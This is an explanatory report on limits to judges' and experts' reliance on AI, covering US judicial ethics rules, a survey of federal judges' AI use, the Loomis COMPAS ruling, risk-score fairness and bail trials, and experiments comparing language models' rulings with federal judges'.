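# Limits on Relying on AI in Courts and Expert Advice

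## How courts use advice, and what it means to limit reliance on AI

Judges, lawyers, expert witnesses and arbitrators (private decision-makers whom the parties to a dispute appoint in place of a court) now use AI systems to look up law, summarise documents, draft text, predict outcomes and find faults in arguments. Courts and regulators in several countries are working out how far these people may rely on AI output. Most of the dispute is about what advice someone who decides a case, or helps someone else decide it, may take from a machine, and what they must do before acting on it. Courts had rules about advice long before computers existed, so this section starts with those rules.

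### What a judge does, and who helps

A judge's main job is adjudication, which means deciding a dispute by finding the facts, applying the law to them and giving a binding result, usually with reasons. If a homeowner sues a builder over a leaking roof, the judge (in some trials, a jury) first decides whether the roof leaked and why. The judge then states what the contract and any building statute required. Some questions have no single correct legal answer, such as how long the builder should get to make repairs or, in a criminal case, which sentence to impose within the range a statute allows. The judge has discretion over these questions, which means she can choose among lawful options for reasons she can defend. The losing side can challenge her reasons in a higher court.

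Appeals guard against some judicial errors better than others. In the US federal courts, appellate judges decide questions of law afresh, but they overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only for clear error and a discretionary choice only for abuse of discretion. If somebody appeals, the appellate court therefore has a fair chance of correcting a misstatement of law, but it will often leave a doubtful finding of fact in place.

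Judges do little of this alone. Law clerks, often recent law graduates, research questions and draft memos and opinions. The parties' lawyers supply arguments and precedents. Expert witnesses, such as an engineer who has inspected the roof, give opinions based on specialised knowledge the judge lacks.

Help given in open court comes with strong safeguards. Each side's lawyers read the other side's filings and have every reason to look for bad citations. A lawyer who signs a filing also vouches that it has a proper purpose and a legal basis, and a judge can sanction a lawyer who signs carelessly or refer the matter to the state bar, as the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) explained in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Experts testify under oath, and the opposing lawyer then cross-examines them about their methods, assumptions and fees.

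Judges face stricter limits on private advice. The Judicial Conference's *Code of Conduct for United States Judges* (2019) bars a judge from considering communications about a pending case made outside the presence of the parties or their lawyers, whether they come from litigants or law professors. She may get written advice on the law from a neutral expert, but she must first tell the parties whom she will consult and on what subject, and she must give them a chance to object and to respond to the advice.

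Law clerks are the large exception. A judge may discuss a case with other judges and with staff whose job is to help her decide it, and the parties normally never see the clerk's memo. The clerk's own duties take the place of disclosure. The U.S. Courts' *Code of Conduct* (2019) for judicial employees covers nearly everyone who works in the federal courts, including interns and volunteers. The judge must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that her clerks follow the ban on outside communications.

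### Which safeguards AI advice escapes

A judge who asks a chatbot about a pending case gets an answer much like a clerk's memo. The federal code, last revised more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, does not settle whether such an answer counts as an outside communication. For state judges, the National Center for State Courts' *AI & the courts* tentatively says that it does, since AI material "could arguably be viewed as information outside the case". It adds that using such material might also breach the rule against judges investigating for themselves. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), guidelines by five judges and a law and computer science professor, also raises this concern, because the parties have had no opportunity to address or rebut what the judge has read.

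That objection would also rule out clerks' memos and the treatises judges consult, since the parties cannot rebut those either. The better argument is that AI advice lacks most of what makes a clerk's private advice tolerable. A judge can ask a clerk why she left out a case, and the clerk has a reputation and a job to lose. A treatise has a named author, and both sides can consult the same text. A chatbot has no oath, licence or code of conduct. Its answers to an identical prompt can differ, as Dixon and colleagues point out, so a party who learned of the exchange afterwards might be unable to reproduce it. Confidentiality, which courts take for granted in a clerk, depends on the AI product. In *AI in Chambers*, Schlegel (2025), a Louisiana appeals judge, tells judges never to upload sealed filings to a public AI platform.

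AI advice in chambers isn't subject to disclosure, cross-examination or professional duties unless a court imposes them. Appeal is only a partial check. The judge is responsible for an order whoever or whatever drafted it, and the losing party can challenge it. But an appeals court reads the record and the judge's reasons, and the exchange with the chatbot will usually be in neither. If a model's summary influenced a finding of fact, the higher court may see no sign of it and will defer to the finding anyway. An appeal also corrects errors only after the order has been issued. Judge Schlegel said in Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* that when judges sign an order, "if there's something wrong in it, that's the law."

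The situation is different when a lawyer or an expert uses the same tool, because the opposing side can still challenge their work. A lawyer who signs a document also has the same duties wherever the text came from.

### Reliance and its failures

Most of the recent tools are language models, AI systems that are trained on text and produce text in answer to a prompt. A clerk might ask one to summarise a long deposition. Their best-known fault is hallucination, or presenting false content as fact. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a federal judge describes a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI version were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague about a transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. Research tools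 tied to a database of real cases can make fake cases less common, but they have more trouble with subtler errors, such as misreporting what a real case decided.

A person relies on an AI system when they let its output change what they believe, write or decide. A judge who reads a model's summary instead of the deposition has relied on the model, even if she quotes none of the summary in her opinion. Over-reliance is following the output when it is wrong, as when a judge signs an order that quotes statutory language the model made up. Under-reliance is rejecting the output when it is right, as when a model correctly warns that a brief omits a controlling precedent and the judge ignores the warning because it came from a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than one would give a person's work. A judge shows this bias if she would ask a clerk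 for the source of a surprising quotation but would accept the same quotation from a model without asking.

Over-reliance gets nearly all the publicity, since a fake case in a signed order is embarrassing and easy to find. Under-reliance is harder to find because nobody keeps a list of the good warnings that judges disregarded. A limit on AI can reduce one error and increase the other, so counting hallucinations is not enough to show whether the limit works.

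### How much US federal judges use AI

The best figures on current use come from a survey by Jaitley and colleagues, who are Northwestern University researchers and one federal judge. They randomly selected 502 judges from their list of 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals court judges, in proportion to the size of each group. They emailed the selected judges a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025 and received 112 replies.

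About 62% of the judges who replied had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The AI research functions in Westlaw, a legal database, were the most popular (38%), followed by ChatGPT (29%). The most common task was legal research (30%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Only 4.5% reported using AI to inform decisions, and 1.8% (two people) selected "make decisions".

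The judges' answers about their own AI use are inconsistent. When asked about tasks, 51% said they did not use AI in their work, but only 38% had answered "never" for every named tool. Fifteen of the judges who said they did not use AI had reported using at least one of the named tools, three of them weekly. The researchers deliberately left "AI" undefined, and some judges probably don't count a feature inside Westlaw. It is safer to say that roughly half to three-fifths of the respondents use AI at work. Their answers about their staff are less reliable. About 40% said others in chambers used AI for legal research, but several said they did not know what their clerks were doing.

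A third of judges permit AI use by staff (7.4% of all respondents also encourage it), 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it without a formal ban, and 24.1% have no official policy. The judges' comments are more informative than these labels. One judge who "formally prohibits" AI lets clerks use it for research in Westlaw, while one who "permits and encourages" it forbids using it to generate the content of orders or opinions, so the two chambers may follow nearly the same rule in practice. Training is limited, with 61% saying that court administrators had offered none or that they weren't sure whether any had been offered. About three-quarters of those who remembered an offer attended.

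How much can 112 replies bear? The researchers calculate a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, for a question on which judges split evenly. That margin covers the luck of the draw. It assumes that the judges who answered resemble the 390 who did not, and drawing names at random cannot guarantee this, because it settles whom the researchers ask and leaves each judge to choose whether to reply. The true share of AI users among the 502 is

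0.223 × (share among those who replied) + 0.777 × (share among those who did not).

Suppose AI use among the judges who did not reply was 42%, or 20 points lower than among those who did. The share for all 502 judges would then be about 46%, no longer a majority. It would be 14% if none of the judges who did not reply had used AI, and 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the estimate depends on the judges who did not reply.

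It is also unclear whether the survey overstates or understates AI use. Enthusiasts may have been keener to reply, while other users may have preferred to keep quiet, particularly two months after two federal judges acknowledged that staff had used AI to draft orders containing errors (Murph, 2026, *Guardrails First*). Linna, one of the survey's leaders, said in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that a random sample gives a good foundation for extrapolating to all federal judges, subject to the limitations of any survey. That is fair in comparison with polls of volunteers, but with a 22% response rate, the limitations matter more than the sampling. The survey supports the conclusion that AI use in federal chambers is common and mostly occasional, and that research is the most common task, but it can't support fine comparisons, especially those involving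 appeals judges, only six of whom replied.

It is also a year old. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), published in August, reports that about half of state and local judges and law clerks use AI for legal research, and that 39% of court professionals say their court provides AI training. Those numbers come from 116 people in all kinds of court jobs, and the report describes no random sampling. The institute also belongs to the company that sells Westlaw. The results are consistent with growth since 2025 but cannot establish it.

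### The kinds of limit

The federal courts' common guidance on AI is still provisional. According to a summary by the Administrative Office of the United States Courts, the interim guidance of July 2025 cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It also recommends independently verifying all AI output and asks users to consider disclosing their use of it. A task force is preparing further guidance and had made 30 recommendations by September 2026, according to *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

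Rules on AI in courts and expert advice, in the United States and elsewhere, draw on a fairly small stock of limits, often several at once:

- Forbidding a task. A judge writing in Law360's *Judges On AI* does not let AI evaluate evidence, draft opinions or recommend outcomes.
- Barring output as the sole or decisive basis. A judge may look at a risk score, a number that estimates a defendant's chance of reoffending or missing court, but needs other grounds that would support the decision without it.
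- Requiring checks. One judge in the Northwestern survey lets staff and lawyers use AI, or "call their cousin", provided the cases they cite are real and the arguments sound.
- Requiring disclosure. The user tells the court or the parties about the AI output, which gives them something to contest.
- Screening evidence for reliability. The judge examines a system's methods before admitting its conclusions, as federal rulemakers proposed in 2025 for machine-learning output that no expert witness presents.
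- Requiring a human decision. All 13 early adopters interviewed for the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* agreed that judges must remain "the deciders", though a signature at the foot of a machine's draft can look the same as a decision.
- Requiring the parties' consent. Federal judges already need it before they meet each side separately to mediate a settlement, and parties could likewise agree in advance to a role for AI in their own case.

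## Risk scores in sentencing: State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling against letting a machine's output decide a case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It concerned COMPAS, a tool that turns a person's criminal record and interview answers into risk scores. COMPAS is far simpler than a language model. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges, reports that researchers who tried to reconstruct the tool found something close to a weighted sum. But the sentencing judge could not see the weights, so he faced much the same problem as a judge reading a chatbot's answer. Researchers have since had a decade to measure how judges use such scores.

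### How the score reached the judge

Prosecutors in La Crosse County said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement dismissed the other three counts but let the judge consider them at sentencing. The two remaining charges carried up to seventeen and a half years.

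The judge, Scott Horne, ordered a presentence report, which came with a COMPAS assessment. The assessment used a bar chart to score Loomis from one to ten on his risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending generally and reoffending violently. All three scores were high. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections had adopted COMPAS in 2012 for its own staff, and the report included a reminder that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison.

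The prosecutor urged Horne to use the scores in choosing the sentence anyway. Horne told Loomis that the assessment identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment tools. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a judge looking at the bars doesn't know how COMPAS compares the defendant with other people, or even whether those people are from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne refused. He said he had used the score to corroborate his own findings and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it.

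### Loomis's three objections

Loomis argued first that the secrecy around COMPAS violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS (now part of equivant), treated the weights used to calculate the score as a trade secret. Loomis cited earlier cases in which judges had used presentence material that the defendant never saw. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought he was in a better position than those defendants because he and Judge Horne had the same copy of the assessment. It listed 21 questions with their answers, such as twelve previous arrests and four new charges or arrests while on probation. Loomis could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts made the score misleading.

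I'd call this a good answer to mistakes in the inputs and almost no answer to mistakes in the weights.

Loomis could correct an error in the number of arrests, but he could not find out whether the formula gave arrests too much weight. For reassurance, the court looked to validation studies, which compare people's scores with what they later did. New York's study found that COMPAS was satisfactorily accurate. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not completed its own study.

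The second objection was that using COMPAS means sentencing an individual on data about groups. Northpointe's own guide describes risk assessment as predicting group behaviour. The corrections department gave the example of a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The court agreed that making such a score the deciding factor in a sentence could violate due process, but it held that a score considered alongside other factors gives the judge fuller information.

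That seems right but incomplete. A judge who guesses that a man with twelve arrests will be arrested again is also relying on what similar people have done. She can add facts that the formula leaves out, such as a new job or a sick parent. To do that well, she needs to know what the formula already covers and how much weight it gives each factor, so its secrecy is still a problem.

Loomis's last objection was to the use of gender. Both sides accepted that men reoffend more often on average, but they disagreed about how COMPAS used that fact. Loomis thought it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared each person with others of the same sex. The court held that either use made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender. It did not decide whether the practice denies men equal protection, because Loomis had not raised that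 claim. That claim might have had a better chance, because in 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that set a higher beer-buying age for men, even though the state cited statistics about young men's drinking.

The Wisconsin justices were unanimous in upholding the sentence, and in 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### The limits and the written warnings

Under the ruling, a judge may not use COMPAS to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may the score be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits, along with five cautions:

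- The developer has kept the weights and the calculation secret.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and Wisconsin has not completed its own validation.
- The Department of Corrections was the intended user, for treatment, supervision and parole, and the tool was not developed for sentencing.

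The court's limits are hard to reconcile with the uses it allowed. A judge may use a low score to divert someone from prison, and may treat any score as one factor in deciding whether supervision in the community would be safe. For a defendant like Loomis, whose alternative to probation was prison, deciding whether supervision would be safe is very close to deciding whether he goes to prison.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to sharpen the rule in a separate opinion. Judges may "consider" COMPAS, she wrote, but they may not "rely" on it, by which she meant depend on it. An appeals court can apply that distinction only if it can tell what the judge would have done without the score. In this case the evidence was Horne's own statement, made while he was defending his sentence. He may well have been right, but nobody could check. (The European Union's highest court later faced a related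 question about credit scores in its SCHUFA ruling.)

Using COMPAS as corroboration is also a problem because its risk scores rest largely on criminal history, which Horne had already counted against Loomis before he treated the high scores as reinforcement. That comes close to counting the same record twice. In another separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests performed as well as COMPAS. A judge who knew this would give the scores much less weight as a second opinion.

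The warnings may not prevent such mistakes. Horne had already read one of them, the reminder about prison and severity, and he still cited the scores when he ruled out probation. The justices treated the reminder as evidence that he knew the limits. He had not seen the full list of cautions, which the court wrote afterwards. One case can't show how judges in general respond to warnings, but the cautions have a more basic weakness because they don't help a judge work out how far to adjust a score. A judge who reads that some studies question how COMPAS rates minority offenders still doesn't know whether to lower a particular defendant's score, or by how much. Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, but a trial judge with less time is unlikely to learn more about it than her own court did. She admitted that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers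 how COMPAS worked and got few answers, after refusing to accept a brief from Northpointe.

A judge can still learn how well the formula works without seeing it. A table showing what share of local people at each score later reoffended would be more useful than a general caution, and a county can produce one without knowing the weights. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) describes a local validation of this kind in South Dakota, for a different score. Such studies usually find modest accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, so a coin flip would get 0.5. Validation would not help a defendant who believes that the formula misjudges him in particular.

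### The dispute over racial error rates

Seven weeks before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of COMPAS. It covered about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated high-risk, and white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated low-risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing mainly that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for defendants of either race.

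Both claims can be true at once. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gaps ProPublica found follow directly from using a score without predictive bias on groups that reoffend at different rates. The reason is an identity that holds for any rating that divides people into high and low risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
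- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who were rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but were rated high risk, out of all those who do not reoffend.

Suppose a group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 0.5, and the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4. Of the 500 who reoffend, the tool rates 60%, or 300, as high risk. Because the PPV is 0.6, those 300 are 60% of everyone rated high risk, so the high-risk group has 500 members, 200 of whom do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 40%.

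Now suppose the second group has the same PPV and FNR but a base rate of 0.3. The tool rates 180 of the 300 reoffenders as high risk, along with 120 of the 700 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 120/700, or about 17%. A high-risk rating is equally reliable in the two groups, yet a person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one in the first group.

Equalising the false positive rates makes the groups differ on another measure. To lower the first group's rate to 17% with the same PPV, the tool would have to miss about 74% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%. If the FNR stayed at 40%, the group's PPV would have to rise to about 78%, so "high risk" would mean a higher chance of reoffending in that group than in the other, where the PPV is 60%. No choice of weights can avoid this trade-off while the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

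So ProPublica's error rates did not by themselves prove that the formula was faulty, but they still matter because a false positive can lead to years in prison. Chouldechova points out that a score without predictive bias can have a disparate impact when people rated high risk receive stricter penalties. A wrong rating does much less harm if a high score leads only to an offer of drug treatment. This is a good argument for Wisconsin's limit on using scores to imprison people. That limit is a better response to the racial gap than a caution that some studies have raised questions.

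The identity also takes the base rates as given. Studies usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, and many crimes never reach the records. If police arrest black people more often for the same conduct, the measured base rates will differ more than actual offending does. A score can then look equally reliable for both groups while overstating the risk for one of them.

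### The Dane County trial

The COMPAS dispute was about the score itself, whereas a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether giving officials a score improves their decisions. The study concerned pretrial release, not sentencing, and used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA rates, from one to six, the risk that a person will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags the risk of violent crime. Its nine inputs are age and eight facts about criminal history. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without depositing money.

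Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, the researchers randomly chose half of the hearings in which the court commissioner, the official who sets bail, would receive the PSA. In the other half the commissioner decided without it. The first analysis was Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, then analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Their counts give these percentages:

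| Share of cases | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond, despite a cash bail recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, despite a signature bond recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The PSA moved decisions towards its recommendations by 5.6 percentage points. Its main effect was on which defendants got cash bail, as the overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

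Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA made no significant difference to commissioners' errors about missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. They counted two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. The second kind can't be observed in any single case, because nobody sees what would have happened on a signature bond. The difference in error rates with and without the PSA can still be estimated, because cases were randomly split between the two groups, so both contain, on average, the same proportion of people who would cause no trouble. If commissioners with the PSA correctly release two more of these people per hundred cases, they must also require cash bail unnecessarily from two fewer.

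The PSA alone would have been harsher than the commissioners. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and always following it would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white arrestees. No hearing left the decision to the PSA, so the researchers could only calculate a range for its errors, but even the favourable end of that range was worse than the commissioners on unnecessary bail. Whether the commissioners did better overall depends on how one weighs the errors. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the commissioners only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35 times. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, which was also harsher and less accurate than the commissioners. Llama 3 is now far behind the best models,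 so this result is mostly of historical interest.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, reached a similar conclusion. Among people with a new-crime score of five, commissioners gave signature bonds to 45% when they had the PSA and 58% when they did not. Yet across all cases, 28% with the PSA and 27% without it led to a new crime, and missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly.

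Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The first is that the PSA sorted people poorly by risk in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The second is that bail decisions had little effect on what arrestees did. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would behave differently depending on the decision. If so, even a perfect score could not have improved outcomes much, and the trial is weaker evidence against scores in settings where the decision has a larger effect.

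Earlier evidence from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, was more encouraging. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county released more defendants with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county changed other policies at the same time and did not randomise, so the PSA may not have caused these results. According to Clark-Bernhardt's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019), Dane County began providing the PSA in all eligible cases in January 2020, four years before the final report on its own results.

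### How often judges depart from scores

Dane County's commissioners went against the PSA's recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where they had seen it. Judges in a second trial, held in four Utah counties, departed from it more often. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from the Utah trial, in which judges worked from paper files without a hearing. When the PSA recommended release without bail, judges required cash bail about 80% of the time if they had not seen the PSA and about 72% of the time if they had. The Utah judges were therefore harsher than the recommendations, while Dane County's commissioners were more lenient. Each jurisdiction writes its own formula for turning scores into recommendations, so a finding that "the score" is harsh or lenient may not apply in another county.

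Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depends on how one weighs the harm of cash bail against the harm of crime. The more harm one thinks cash bail does, the better the decisions made with the PSA look. Imai and colleagues also point out that risk scores in general predict what a person will do if released, but not whether bail would change it. Two people can have the same score even if bail would stop one from offending and make the other more likely to offend. The same limitation applies at sentencing, where Loomis's scores gave Horne no information about whether prison would make Loomis less likely to reoffend than probation would.

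Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find frequent overrides in other studies too, and at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Laboratory studies also find modest effects. In Virginia, where judges received a risk score at sentencing, its influence declined over time. The reviewers see little sign of over-reliance in this evidence, and they are probably right about the average judge and this kind of tool. But frequent overrides could just as well mean under-reliance. Virginia judges were more likely to depart towards longer sentences when the offender was black. A study of 62 judges found that some outperformed the algorithm by overriding it, apparently because they used facts such as aggravating circumstances well. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address predicted little.

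Evidence also suggests that a better algorithm could help if judges followed it. The review describes a simulation in which letting a machine-learning model decide whom to release cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. These estimates don't contradict the field trials, which measured the effect of much simpler scores that officials could ignore.

Officials outside the courts also treat scores selectively. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decisions to match it. Judges may behave differently, but the finding suggests that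 an average rate of agreement can obscure heavy use of extreme scores.

Recent research also casts doubt on how much any single score reveals about a person. In a November summary of a new study, Castillo (2026) reports that models with similar accuracy can give the same prisoner different risk ratings. The study proposes using the lower rating when this happens. Unlike the Wisconsin cautions, this would give a judge a definite instruction for handling uncertainty. It would also give lower ratings to some people who go on to reoffend, and a court cannot decide from accuracy figures alone how many such mistakes to accept.

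## Language models given the same cases as federal judges

A language model can read a whole case file and return a ruling with reasons, whereas a risk score gives a judge only one number about a defendant. Researchers can therefore give a model the same cases as judges and compare the rulings. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, have done this twice, using cases that US federal judges had already decided in earlier experiments. Both times, the main model they tested followed the law more often than the judges did, as the experimenters defined the law. Posner and Saran do not conclude from this that the models are better judges.

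### A war crimes appeal

The first case comes from an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn ran on 31 federal judges. They adapted a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an allied army whose troops killed civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes. The appeal depended on whether the law required prosecutors to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

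Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant in a 2×2 design. Some judges received an earlier tribunal decision that specific direction is unnecessary, which supports the conviction. The others received a decision that it is necessary, which supports reversal. The defendant either regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The researchers assumed that remorse has no bearing on the legal question. They later gave the same case to 91 students.

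In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave each version of the case 25 times to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began. They told the model that it was an appeals judge at the tribunal and asked it to affirm or reverse, with a paragraph of reasons. The trial judgment alone was almost twice as long as GPT-4o's input limit, so the model worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent, plus the full text of everything else.

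The differences between groups that Posner and Saran report give these shares of decisions upholding the conviction:

| Version | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precedent for conviction, remorseful defendant | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Precedent for conviction, defiant defendant | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Precedent for reversal, remorseful defendant | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Precedent for reversal, defiant defendant | 88% | 61% | 72% |

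The precedent had a clear effect on the decisions of GPT-4o and the students, but remorse did not. The judges upheld the defiant man's conviction far more often than the remorseful man's. They were also more likely to uphold a conviction when the precedent was against it, and nobody has explained this well.

GPT-4o upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of the runs where the precedent supported reversal, so Posner and Saran are generous in saying that it applies precedent correctly. Across all four versions of the case, it followed the precedent in 61 of 100 runs, compared with 13 of the 31 judges and roughly two-thirds of the students. The tribunal's judges were free to depart from the precedent, so these departures weren't necessarily mistakes. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, since appeals courts usually affirm. When they asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's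 ruling as a legal scholar, it disagreed with the conviction much more often where the precedent supported reversal.

The result for the judges is fragile too. Almost all of the sympathy effect comes from the ten judges who had a remorseful defendant and a precedent for conviction, six of whom reversed. With the other precedent, remorse made hardly any difference. Three of the 31 judges also entered a decision that contradicted their own written reasons, and Spamann and Klöhn had to correct the data.

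Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that real judges consider sympathy, and it mentioned the defendant's remorse but dismissed it. They asked how 25 judges would vote, and it predicted 17 or 18 votes to affirm in every version of the case. It predicted that five fictional judges with different philosophies would disagree, but when they told it to adopt each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. Only the scholar prompt produced a sympathy effect. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards the judges, although they report that the model agreed more often with the remorseful defendant's conviction, which is the opposite of the judges' pattern.

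The researchers also tested six other models. Twelve of fourteen further runs of the experiment produced results closer to the students' than to the judges', though some still differed widely from the students'. Gemini 3 Pro, which read the full file, differed from the students by 33 percentage points on average and from the judges by about 60. A model that followed the precedent every time would show roughly the same gaps, but GPT-4o was far from doing so.

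### A car accident and a cap on damages

War crimes appeals are not typical of an American judge's work, so the second experiment used a routine question. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used language models to repeat a study that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. In the case, Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car accident while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has already valued her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law, as the file presents it, caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

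Klerman and Spamann varied three things, giving eight versions. The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. The accident happened in Kansas and both friends lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. Either Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic party.

Take the version in which Parker sues in South Dakota, the accident happened in Nebraska, both friends lived in Kansas, and Parker is the sympathetic one. A judge who follows the law as Klerman and Spamann define it would reason as follows:

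1. A federal court uses the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits, so South Dakota's rules decide between Kansas and Nebraska.
2. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the accident and the parties. The judge considers where the injury and the conduct that caused it took place, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred.
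3. The Restatement, a summary of legal principles that South Dakota's courts follow here, adds that when both parties live in one state, that state is likely to have the most significant relationship on the issue of damages.
4. In two earlier cases, South Dakota's supreme court applied the law of the parties' shared home state even though the injury had happened elsewhere.
5. Parker and Rodgers both lived in Kansas. Rodgers has since moved to South Dakota, but only their homes at the time of the accident count. Kansas law therefore applies, and Parker gets $250,000.

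Two of the eleven judges given this version chose Kansas, while GPT-5 chose it in all 25 runs. In the version where Parker sued in Wyoming, the expected answer was Nebraska, because Wyoming applies the law of the place where the accident happened. All four judges given that version answered correctly, and so did GPT-5.

These are the results for all eight versions, with the two sympathy conditions combined:

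| Court | Accident in | Expected law | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

Of the 61 judges, 32 (52%) reached the expected answer, compared with 200 of 200 GPT-5 runs. The judges chose Nebraska law 70% of the time when it was the expected answer and 68% of the time when it wasn't, so the governing law seems to have made almost no difference to them as a group. Sympathy had no significant effect on them either. But the 52% figure mostly reflects the South Dakota versions, which 48 of the judges had. Of the 13 judges who had the Wyoming versions, 10 reached the expected answer.

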